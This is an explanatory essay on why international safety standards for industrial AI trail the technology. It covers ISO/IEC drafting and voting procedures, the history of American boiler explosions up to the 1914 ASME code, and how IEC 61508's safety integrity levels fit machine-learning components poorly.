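# Why industrial AI safety standards lag behind AI development, and what would close the gap

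## Safety standards, how they are made, and what counts as lag

Industrial safety standards set out how engineers can show that a machine, a vehicle, an aircraft or a process plant is safe enough to use. They cover, for example, how fast a robot arm may move near a person, or how often a shut-off valve may fail when a tank overfills. Most were written for equipment whose designers had fully specified its behaviour in drawings, wiring or program code. Engineers fit a machine-learning component's behaviour to data instead of writing it out, so nobody can check that behaviour line by line.

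Such components are already in use. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, warehouse robots pick goods with learned vision, and plant operators use learned models to predict when a pump will fail. Yet most of the standards for deciding when these uses are safe enough are still drafts, or contain guidance without requirements. International AI standards are very new even in machine maintenance, where a wrong prediction more often causes financial loss than death. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a Chinese press report of November 2026, describes the first part of a series on predictive maintenance as the first international standard on AI for maintaining industrial equipment.

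"Industrial AI" here means AI in or around machines, vehicles, aircraft and process plants. It excludes chatbots and hiring software, except where the same law or standard covers them.

### Who writes the standards, and why anyone follows them

A consensus standard is a set of requirements or guidance that a recognised body has approved after drafting, comment and voting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish most of the international standards that matter for industrial safety. ISO covers most fields of industry, and the IEC covers electrical and electronic equipment, including most control systems. Their members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany. These national bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, many of them engineers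 whose employers pay for their time.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members must adopt each European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so a single vote can change national standards in more than thirty countries. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, writes the European standards for the EU AI Act.

ISO and IEC share a committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42 for short). Its parent committee, JTC 1, handles information technology. JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42, the ISO and IEC boards took up the proposal in November 2017, and the new committee first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 writes general AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that are applying AI in their own fields.

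That second job matters a good deal for machines because SC 42 is not responsible for the safety standards for robots, cars or chemical plants. ISO lists among its liaison partners the separate committees for safety of machinery, robotics, aircraft, vehicle electronics and industrial process control, each with its own members, working practices and backlog. A robot maker may therefore need the robotics committee to act even after SC 42 has published a general AI standard.

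SC 42 has produced many documents, but their number is a poor guide to how well they cover dangerous machinery. In December 2020 ISO counted six published documents and 22 under development, and iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 published. Many of the projects in the committee's own history concern vocabulary, data quality, bias, governance and software life cycles. A small share concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job correctly. SC 42 approved a project for a guidance report on functional safety and AI in April 2020, but it did not agree until April 2023 to put to a vote a proposal for a companion document with requirements.

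ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but they can gain force, most directly through law. A regulation may name a standard, which makes it binding on everyone the regulation covers. The EU prefers a looser link, in which a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Trade law also encourages governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives these standards a special status, and members are expected to base their technical rules on them where they can.

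Contracts probably matter as much in daily practice. An oil company ordering a shutdown system will require in the purchase order that the system meet IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, at a stated safety integrity level (one of four grades that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously). A supplier who cannot show this loses the sale. Insurers can make cover, or its price, depend on compliance. After an accident, a court deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care will often look at the standards at the time.

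Compliance is not a complete defence, though. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The appeals court held the tugs' owners liable for going to sea without working receivers, even though few operators in the trade carried them, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Makers of industrial AI may therefore be liable even if they meet an outdated standard, and where no standard exists, they cannot cite compliance in their defence.

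### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), set out the rules of procedure. This common edition replaced the two organizations' separate rulebooks and has been in force since 5 October 2026. Its central idea is consensus, defined as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and other committee leaders judge whether consensus exists. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but consensus does not require unanimity, so an opponent has no veto.

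A project begins with a *proposal*, which a national body or another committee may submit. Countries join a committee either as participating members, who take an active part and vote, or as observers. The participating members have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts to do the work. A popular proposal can still fail for lack of experts, which is a real risk in a field where few people know both machine learning and safety engineering. A committee may ask for an exception when only a handful of countries have the knowledge.

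A working group of the nominated experts then writes a *working draft*. This stage has no fixed length. When the group agrees on a text, it sends it to the whole committee as a *committee draft*, and members have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. If the disagreements are serious, it issues further drafts until the chair finds consensus or the members abandon the project. A chair who thinks the experts already agree may skip the committee draft.

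The *enquiry draft* comes next, and all national bodies, including those with no seat on the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on it. If it passes but needs technical changes, the committee prepares a *final draft* for a six-week vote. By then the technical content can no longer change, and comments are held for the next revision. *Publication* follows within six weeks of approval.

For an enquiry draft or final draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. The second condition can be harder to meet than the first. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and nine against. The 70 per cent in favour meets the first condition, but if nobody else votes, the draft fails because 30 per cent of votes are negative. If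 ten countries from outside the committee also vote yes, the negative share falls to 22.5 per cent and the draft passes. So a little over a quarter of the committee can stop a standard, unless enough countries that took no part in writing it vote in favour.

### Where the three years go

A committee has 36 months to bring a project from acceptance to the final-draft stage. If it misses that deadline, the ISO or IEC head office automatically cancels the project, though an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Until October 2026, ISO committees chose among tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), a circular from ISO's director of standardization policy, calls the new single limit stricter. It is looser in one respect, because ISO's planning chart for the old tracks set month 36 as the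 end point for publication, whereas the new limit covers only the work before the final vote.

The table adds up the time that ballots, comment periods and translation take in an ordinary project that goes through each stage once. The 2026 ISO/IEC rules set no period for translation between English and French, so the figure of about nine weeks comes from ISO's older chart.

| Step | Ordinary project | Shortest route | Inside the 36 months? |
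|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the proposal | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | No, before |
| Comments on the committee draft | 8 weeks | skipped | Yes |
| Translation of the enquiry draft | about 9 weeks | none, if drafted in both languages | Yes |
| Vote on the enquiry draft | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | Yes |
| Preparation of the final draft for the vote | up to 12 weeks | skipped | No, after |
| Vote on the final draft | 6 weeks | skipped | No, after |
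| Publication | up to 6 weeks | up to 6 weeks | No, after |

In an ordinary project, the fixed steps of voting and translation take about 29 weeks of the 36 months, or less than a fifth. That leaves about 127 weeks, or 29 months, for drafting and argument. Shortening ballots would therefore speed up only the smaller part of the process of making AI standards.

Those 29 months are unevenly divided, however. A project must reach the enquiry stage at least six months before the limit, and translation and the enquiry vote take up about 21 of the last 26 weeks. A committee that debates until the last permitted day then has roughly five weeks to resolve comments from every country that voted, unless it gets the extension. It is therefore sensible to finish debating well before month 30, but that may be hard when the science is unsettled.

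A standard can also take longer than the limit from start to finish, because the limit excludes the proposal vote and the final steps. Including these, the longest ordinary project takes about three years and eight months, or a year more with the extension. Before the proposal vote, a committee may also list a subject as a preliminary item for up to 24 months, an option meant for technologies not yet mature enough for a target date.

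At the other extreme, the fixed steps would take 26 weeks if a proposer arrived with a finished draft, won an eight-week vote, persuaded the chair to skip the committee draft, and passed the enquiry with no technical changes. The adoption process, which replaced the old fast track in October, is quicker still. A committee takes a document that another organisation has already published, votes for four weeks on whether to try to adopt it, and then holds the ordinary 12-week enquiry. Publication can follow within six weeks, for a total of 22 weeks. However, if the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, and the document is either dropped or moved to the ordinary process.

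*JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025), a draft plan for SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, acknowledges that many information technology standards start in industry consortia, partly because people see consortia as easier and faster. According to the plan, JTC 1 has 47 participating countries, more than 4,500 experts and over 500 standards in development.

### Documents short of a full standard

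A committee that cannot reach full consensus in time, or does not want to try yet, can choose from several interim deliverables. Each goes through an eight-week ballot instead of the enquiry and final votes.

A *Technical Report* gives information only. ISO and IEC do not allow it to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so engineers may learn from it, but a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. A simple majority of participating members can approve one. SC 42's first document on functional safety and AI was a Technical Report.

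A *Technical Specification* may contain requirements. It suits a subject that is still developing, or a draft that fails to win approval as a full standard. It must be approved by two-thirds of the participating members that vote. Two Technical Specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, which is useful when nobody knows yet which method will win, but less useful to a buyer who wants one answer.

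A *Publicly Available Specification*, or PAS, is meant for urgent market needs. It too may contain requirements, but a simple majority is enough to approve it, and a chair can put a document from an outside organisation directly to a vote. Within six years, the committee must turn the PAS into another type of document or let it lapse.

Full standards have no fixed lifespan. Each has a stability date, until which users can expect the text to stay the same. Stability dates replace ISO's older system of periodic reviews in May 2027. A first edition's date can be at most five years away, and each time the committee confirms the document, it may add up to 12 more years. A committee can start a revision earlier, even while the current edition is still at the enquiry stage, but the revision is a new project that must go through the drafting and voting stages again. Infrequent revision hardly matters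 for a steel flange, but it means that a machine learning standard whose technical content was fixed some months before publication could stay unchanged for five years afterwards.

### Three ways to measure the lag

"Standards lag" can mean any of three periods, each ending when a standard that covers the technology comes out. The period can start with the technology's first use, with its first serious accident, or on the date by which a law needs the standard to work as planned.

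The length of the lag depends heavily on where the count starts, as a hypothetical case shows. In January 2015 a company starts selling a camera system that uses a learned model to stop a metal press when a hand comes near. In January 2022 the system fails to recognise a gloved hand, and a worker loses two fingers. A new law requires makers of such systems to prove that they are reliable from January 2027, and its drafters counted on a standard to explain how. The committee publishes that standard in January 2028. The lag is 13 years from first use, six from the first serious accident and one from the date the legal requirement takes effect. Had the committee published the standard in July 2026, an official could truthfully have called it six months early, even though the system had been on sale for more than 11 years.

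Each of these starting points has a problem. First use is hard to date when a technology spreads from laboratories through trials into products. The first serious accident can be counted only if someone reports it and traces it to the learned component, and a technology that has hurt nobody has no accident lag, however long it has gone without a standard. The date by which a law needs a standard depends on a timetable that legislators can change. The end point can shift as well. If the committee in the example had published a Technical Report in 2024, someone eager to show progress might measure the lag to that date, four years before any manufacturer had a requirement to meet.

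The official 36-month limit measures none of the three. Suppose the committee in the example accepted its project in the middle of 2024. It could have met every deadline in the Directives and still published 13 years after first use, because more than nine of those years passed before it accepted the project. A slow procedure and a late start therefore need separate remedies.

The worry that rules trail technology is much older than machine learning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the harm is plain, factories, habits and investments depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues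 gave a related complaint its usual name in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011). Marchant argued that many laws are written as if technology stood still, and that the institutions that could update them are getting slower. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If standards committees are late because their procedures and habits are slow, then deadlines, more staff and quicker routes should help. But if nobody yet knows how to show that a learned component is safe, a committee that works faster will still be unable to write a firm requirement.

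## Steam boilers: from explosions to the 1914 ASME code

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel that holds water under pressure, which lets the water get far hotter than its ordinary boiling point. If the shell tears, much of that water turns to steam at once. The handbook *Steam* reports an estimate by Robert Thurston, the first president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), that a cubic foot of water heated under 60 to 70 pounds per square inch (psi) has about the energy of a pound of gunpowder. American industry used high-pressure boilers for more than a century before it had a national standard for building them. This was partly because engineers did not know for decades why boilers burst, but most of the remedies that eventually worked were available long before legislators required them.

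### High-pressure steam and the first explosions

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 psi, and he opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon brought out high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Boilers did not improve as fast. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, tells this history in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She writes that engineers soon understood how steam acted in the cylinder but knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler, how corrosion weakened it or why it exploded. They fitted safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing, partly because owners and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices.

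According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the *Washington* in June 1816, nine years after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat. The US Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions had killed 2,562 people by 1848.

Sensible proposals came almost immediately. In 1817 Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel to investigate steamboat safety. The panel could not explain why boilers exploded, but it recommended testing them, as gunmakers tested barrels, and fitting two safety valves, one locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice, but Congress required both precautions on steamboats 35 years later.

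### What the Franklin Institute found

In February 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed perhaps 60 people, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help, telling investigators that explosions were none of the government's business. The Treasury then agreed to pay about $1,500 for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

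The Institute's team built one test boiler of glass and another of iron, and blew up others in a quarry. Its results overturned several popular theories. The team showed that water in a boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, though many people blamed explosions on hydrogen produced this way. Adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure in the experiments, whereas engineers had thought the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The team also found that a slow rise in pressure could cause an explosion just as deadly as a sudden one. It confirmed that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that had no water against it. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how much load iron, steel and copper could bear when hot.

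The Institute submitted its findings in 1836 and 1837, along with proposed minimum standards for safety devices and crews. Few of the people who ran boilers saw them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that only 500 copies of the report appeared, apart from its publication in the Institute's journal. The findings could have saved lives, but they did not spread widely until 1849, when the Patent Office published long extracts in a printing of 10,000.

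### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

Disputes over the cause of explosions were only one obstacle to a boiler law in Congress. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's paper, also lists opposition from steamboat owners and doubts that the Constitution allowed the federal government to interfere with private property. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people by one count and more than 180 by another. Congress passed its first boiler law soon afterwards.

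The law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Inspectors' income came from the $5 fees that boat owners paid them, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect on explosions.

The 1852 law supplied the inspection criteria. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which the law capped at 110 psi. This hydrostatic test is fairly safe because water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits with little force. Inspectors could carry it out without a theory of why boilers exploded. The law also required a locked safety valve, an adequate supply of feed water and boiler plate stamped with its quality. A new Steamboat Inspection Service licensed engineers, and the government took over the cost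 of inspections, as western shipowners had wanted.

Explosions on the western rivers averaged 43 per billion person-miles in 1825–32, 8.7 in 1845–52 and 2.3 in 1853–60, based on annual figures from Langlois and colleagues. The rate fell by about 80 per cent before there was an effective federal law, and by nearly three-quarters again afterwards. Much of the early improvement probably came from small changes in workshops and engine rooms. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because crews kept up steam while the boat was stopped, but the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped too. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. One important change was the separately driven "doctor pump", which kept the water flowing. It became common shortly before the 1852 law, so the law's own effect is harder to isolate. Even so, Langlois and colleagues estimate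 that if the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate in 1853–60 would have been two to three times as high.

Disasters continued. In April 1865, three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people died, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

### How insurers made inspection pay

The 1852 law did not cover boilers in factories, mills and locomotives. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* said there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and called the states' supervision of land boilers so inefficient that it was almost worthless.

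Insurers filled part of the gap. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester, England, formed an association to inspect boilers, and in 1859 a British company began selling insurance with inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. Its combination of insurance and inspection is a precedent for current proposals that insurers back AI standards.

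*Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries that Fitch wrote around 1915, describes the boiler insurers' business model. In Hartford's early years, a plant with two boilers at 80 psi and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year. Higher pressures could raise the premium to $60, so owners paid for the extra risk they took. Inspection took about half of the industry's premium income, but Fitch warned that cutting it could raise claims by much more than it saved. A missed defect could cost the inspector's employer money, whereas the inspectors of 1838 received $5 whether or not they missed one. In 1915 Hartford's inspectors recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous.

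This system reached only owners who chose to buy insurance. Locomotive boilers had a very poor accident record, yet most were uninsured. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) gives Hartford's national count for 1880 as 170 explosions and 259 deaths, with sawmills and other woodworking plants the largest group.

Inspectors could also miss defects. The American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that burst at its usual 90 psi and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for at most five minutes. One hidden danger was cracking in the lap seam, where one plate overlaps the next. These cracks grow slowly, and Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, says the only reliable ways to find them are to cut notches in the seam or X-ray it.

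The insurer Hartford also developed standards for boilers in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the next year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The association campaigned for state inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, and failed each time, as the boiler maker Meier (1903) recalled in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*. Legislators thought that any such law would be a hardship for the makers and buyers of portable boilers, which farmers and oil drillers used. Those boilers most needed attention. Meier counted 1,985 reported explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the towns had far more steam power.

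The steamboat inspection service's figures for 1901 imply that escaping steam killed about 22 of some 306 million passengers. State legislators who rejected inspection of boilers on land in the 1890s had decades of evidence that it could work on steamboats.

### From Brockton to a national code

On 10 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed, and burning coals started fires fed by gas from broken lines. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* reports 58 dead and 117 injured. No state had a legal boiler code at the time, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

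Massachusetts set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and covered details such as rivets and safety plugs. Boilers still exploded after that. In December 1910, one at an ice company near Pittsfield killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*.

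Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to want uniform rules, because a boiler built for sale across the country might have to satisfy every state that had a law. C.E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, described seeing one boiler with 22 stamps.

Meier, who had become ASME's president, proposed a single code in 1911. ASME formed a committee that September under John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board. The other members included two professors, two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer and an insurance company's engineer. The 114-page code was dated 1914, but ASME issued it in spring 1915, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*.

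Some boiler makers opposed limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements from those for stationary boilers. Other engineers and company officials found the code too complicated or too close to regulation. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, objected to "state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage rival companies, including his own.

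ASME could not make anyone follow the code, so it depended on states and cities to adopt it. In December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the code uniformly, so that a boiler with one stamp could be sold in many states. By 1924 manufacturers had put the board's stamp on 20,000 boilers. Some states took much longer to adopt the code. Maine's legislature was still considering a bill to create a board of boiler rules in 1925, and a bill to bring the state's rules into line with the ASME code came before it in 1957. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states and all Canadian provinces have now adopted parts of the code by law.

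### Measuring the lag

The ASME code came about 115 years after high-pressure engines arrived, soon after 1800, and 99 years after the first serious accident, if that was the *Washington* in 1816. Both lags are 26 years shorter if the manufacturers' voluntary specification of 1889 counts as the standard.

The third measure, which counts from the date a law needed a standard, gives a very different result. No law depended on the ASME code before it was written, and Massachusetts had written its own rules. The clearest case of a law without a standard was the 1838 steamboat act, which required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should check. That lag lasted 14 years, until Congress itself wrote the criteria into law.

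Drafting the code accounts for very little of the century-long delay. ASME's committee took about three and a half years, roughly as long as ISO and IEC now allow for an ordinary project. The table compares the dates when engineers had the main pieces of knowledge with the dates when American law first used them.

| What was missing at first | When it became available | First US legal requirement |
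|---|---|---|
| A test for finished boilers | Proposed in 1817 | Steamboats, 1852 |
| Evidence on how boilers burst | 1836, widely circulated in 1849 | Feed-water rule for steamboats, 1852 |
| Measurements of plate strength | 1837 | Strength stamps on steamboat plate, 1872 |
| A common specification for building boilers | 1888–89 | Massachusetts, 1908 |
| X-ray examination of welded boiler drums | 1930s | Too late for the 1914 code |

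Until about 1850, ignorance and unwillingness to act both delayed boiler regulation, and opponents could reasonably argue that too little was known. After 1852, ignorance is a weak excuse for the lack of rules on land, because steamboat inspectors were already using a test that worked. It is weaker still after 1889, when the manufacturers themselves had agreed on a specification and were asking for inspection laws. Engineers wrote a useful code even though they still could not reliably find every crack.

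### How much the code reduced explosions

Meier's counts average about 195 boiler explosions a year from 1886 to 1896. ASME estimates that roughly 100,000 boilers were in service in 1890, so about one in 500 exploded each year. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, where, according to Leveson's article for IEEE PSES, strict standards had been in force since the late nineteenth century. These totals do not account for the number of boilers in each country, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that enforcing standards prevented deaths in Britain, even without the ASME code.

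There seems to be no comparable national count for the years after 1915, so the code's own effect is hard to measure. Explosions became rare, but several other things also changed. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and stronger seams, with the plates butted edge to edge, had come into use. Federal rules for locomotive boilers were already reducing explosions on the railroads when Fitch wrote. Welded drums and X-ray inspection followed in the 1930s.

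The number of boilers at risk also changed. Plants that had once used two or three boilers were installing a single large one. Fitch also expected electricity to displace many steam plants, though around 1915 it had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. Factory steam therefore declined mostly after the code, in the same years as the fall in explosions that people usually credit to the code.

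## IEC 61508: computers, then machine learning, in industrial safety systems

A boiler's safety valve is mechanical, and steam pushes it open when the pressure gets too high. Modern chemical plants, refineries and power stations also have electronic protection. Sensors measure the pressure in a vessel, and if it exceeds a limit, a controller closes a valve to cut off the supply. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such electronic safety systems, and other committees have adapted it for particular industries, including road vehicles in ISO 26262. IEC 61508 has lagged behind technology twice, first when computers replaced relays in the controller, and again when engineers began to use machine learning.

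### The first lag: from relays to software

Plant safety systems once used electromechanical relays, which are switches that a small current opens or closes. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmable controllers began to replace them. *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), explains why many engineers distrusted the controllers. An engineer could follow a relay circuit on a drawing, whereas a software fault could stay hidden until an unusual operating condition triggered it. Programs were easier to change than wiring, so an update could introduce a new fault. There was also no widely accepted way to develop safety-critical software.

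The controllers could, however, report their own faults, record how quickly valves responded and handle logic that would have needed an impractical amount of wiring. In 1987 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, issued guidance on using programmable electronics in safety systems. The international standard followed in December 1998, with the first part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998). IEC completed the seven-part set in 2000 and replaced it in 2010 with a second edition, which was still current in autumn 2026.

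The lag from first use was about 18 years, counting from 1980, and 11 of those years came after the British guidance. The lag from the first serious accident is harder to measure, because the best-known early accidents with safety software happened in hospitals, and medical equipment has its own standards. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers had replaced hardware interlocks with software, gave six patients massive overdoses. Counting from 1985, the lag was 13 years.

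IEC 61508 ended this first lag even though nobody had found a practical way to measure the reliability of a complex program. The standard sets numerical targets for each safety function as a whole, but for the software it specifies how developers should work. This compromise has worked well for conventional programs, but it is the main reason machine learning fits the standard badly.

### Safety integrity levels

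The target for a safety function depends on how much risk it has to remove. Suppose a vessel with no protection would burst once in 10 years, and the company can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 times the plant needs it, which puts it in SIL 2, the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

IEC 61508 rates a function that has to act no more than once a year by the average probability that it fails when needed. It rates a function that acts more often or works continuously, such as a guard on a busy press, by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table expresses that rate as the average time between failures. Its last column gives the failure-free running time needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function meets the minimum for its level.

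| Level | Chance of failing when needed (acts once a year or less) | Average hours between dangerous failures (acts more often) | Failure-free hours needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
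| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Engineers can usually calculate these figures for hardware without waiting centuries, because parts break at random and plants keep records of how often. For example, a shut-off valve might jam about once in a million hours, and staff might test it once a year. A jam would then go unnoticed for six months on average, or 4,380 hours, so the chance that the valve is stuck when it has to close is about 4,380 in a million, or 0.44 per cent, which is within SIL 2. If the valve jams more often than expected, staff can compensate by testing it more often.

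Unlike hardware, software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and causes a failure every time the triggering conditions occur, so repeating last year's test gives the same result.

### Three million hours without a failure

One way round this is to treat the software as a black box, run it for a long time and count the dangerous failures. If these occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, an engineer needs a failure-free run long enough to bring this probability down to 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ.

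SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing that a system meets this limit requires a run of about 3 million hours, or some 340 years for a single unit. One dangerous failure during the run would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 years.

A manufacturer with 1,000 identical units could collect 3 million hours in about four months. However, the units would have to work in the same conditions as those sold later, and someone would have to notice every dangerous failure. The second condition is difficult to meet because some dangerous failures cause no harm. If a camera fails to detect a worker's hand while the press is still, nobody is hurt and there may be no record.

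Retraining makes the problem worse, because a retrained model may behave differently from the one that built up the record. If the manufacturer retrains every three months, 1,000 units accumulate only about 2.2 million hours on each version, so the count restarts before it reaches 3 million. For SIL 3, the fleet would need nearly 14,000 units. Some of the old evidence may still count if the manufacturer can show that the new version behaves the same way where it matters. But that requires analysing the model, and black-box testing is attractive because it avoids this.

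By the same arithmetic, it takes about 3,000 correct responses in a row to show that the probability of failure per demand is below one in 1,000. A camera system can process thousands of recorded scenes in an afternoon, but the scenes have to be independent of each other and representative of what the camera will see in use. The rare situations missing from the recordings may well be the dangerous ones.

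### How conventional software avoids the test

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists techniques for each stage of development instead of requiring developers of conventional software to run it for 340 years. It rates each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. For example, in Lundteigen's summary of the table on programming languages, a strongly typed language, which lets the compiler catch many errors, is highly recommended at every level. Checks on error-prone language features are highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4.

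These techniques work because the developers start from a written specification. If it requires the system to shut down a reactor at high pressure, a reviewer can trace that requirement to a particular pressure sensor, its input channel, the comparison in the program and the output that closes a valve. Suppliers restrict the programs further to keep the review manageable. Lundteigen describes an ABB safety controller on which programmers may not use loops in the safety-rated version of one language. The resulting programs have few enough possible paths that reviewers can examine each one.

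The link between these techniques and the failure rates in the table is based more on engineering judgement than on measurement. A developer who uses the techniques for SIL 3 may claim SIL 3 for the software without having observed it run for 30 million hours. Engineers accept this because they can read the design and see what the software will do.

### One line about artificial intelligence

In the 2010 edition, one line in the part 3 tables mentions AI. It rates the technique "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2 to SIL 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, treats this as advice against using AI in general above SIL 1.

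Experts disagree about how broadly the line applies. Lundteigen tells students that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, wrote in KAN's 2022 *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the standard contained "no usable information" on AI.

Read literally, the line allows AI with justification. Under the standard's own definition, developers who want to use a technique that is not recommended should justify it during safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor. The line also covers only AI that predicts or corrects faults, which excludes a camera that recognises hands. Part 7 of the standard, an overview of techniques, even suggests that AI could support supervision efficiently in a separate channel of a system, using rules that developers might derive directly from the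 specification and check against it. That describes an expert system, a program that applies explicit rules, which was the leading industrial form of AI in the 1980s. The same entry was already in the first edition, so it was almost certainly not written with modern machine learning in mind.

An annex to part 3 better supports Lundteigen's stricter reading. It lists properties that safety software should have, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Each is hard to achieve with a trained neural network. A manufacturer could therefore persuade an assessor that the line on AI does not apply and still fail to meet the rest of the standard.

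### Why a learned component is hard to review

The first international guidance on this problem is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. The AI committee SC 42 began this Technical Report in April 2020 and wrote it with experts from the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. Steimers and Bömer expected publication in mid-2022, but ISO/IEC put the final draft to a vote only in October 2023 and published the report on 8 January 2024. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

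TR 5469 traces the difficulty to the missing specification. In machine learning, the training data largely replace the specification, and no individual statement in the data corresponds to a requirement. For instance, engineers may want a vehicle to detect every pedestrian on the road, but they would struggle to list every kind of person who counts as a pedestrian, such as someone in a wheelchair.

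Machine learning also makes it hard to deal with one hazard at a time. In conventional software, engineers usually design and test a separate measure for each hazard. With a learned model, they might add pictures of gloved hands to the training data after an accident, but retraining may also change how the model responds to bare hands. Testing is less efficient too. Testers of a conventional program can target each branch of the code, knowing roughly which requirement it serves, but they can't use a neural network's internal structure this way.

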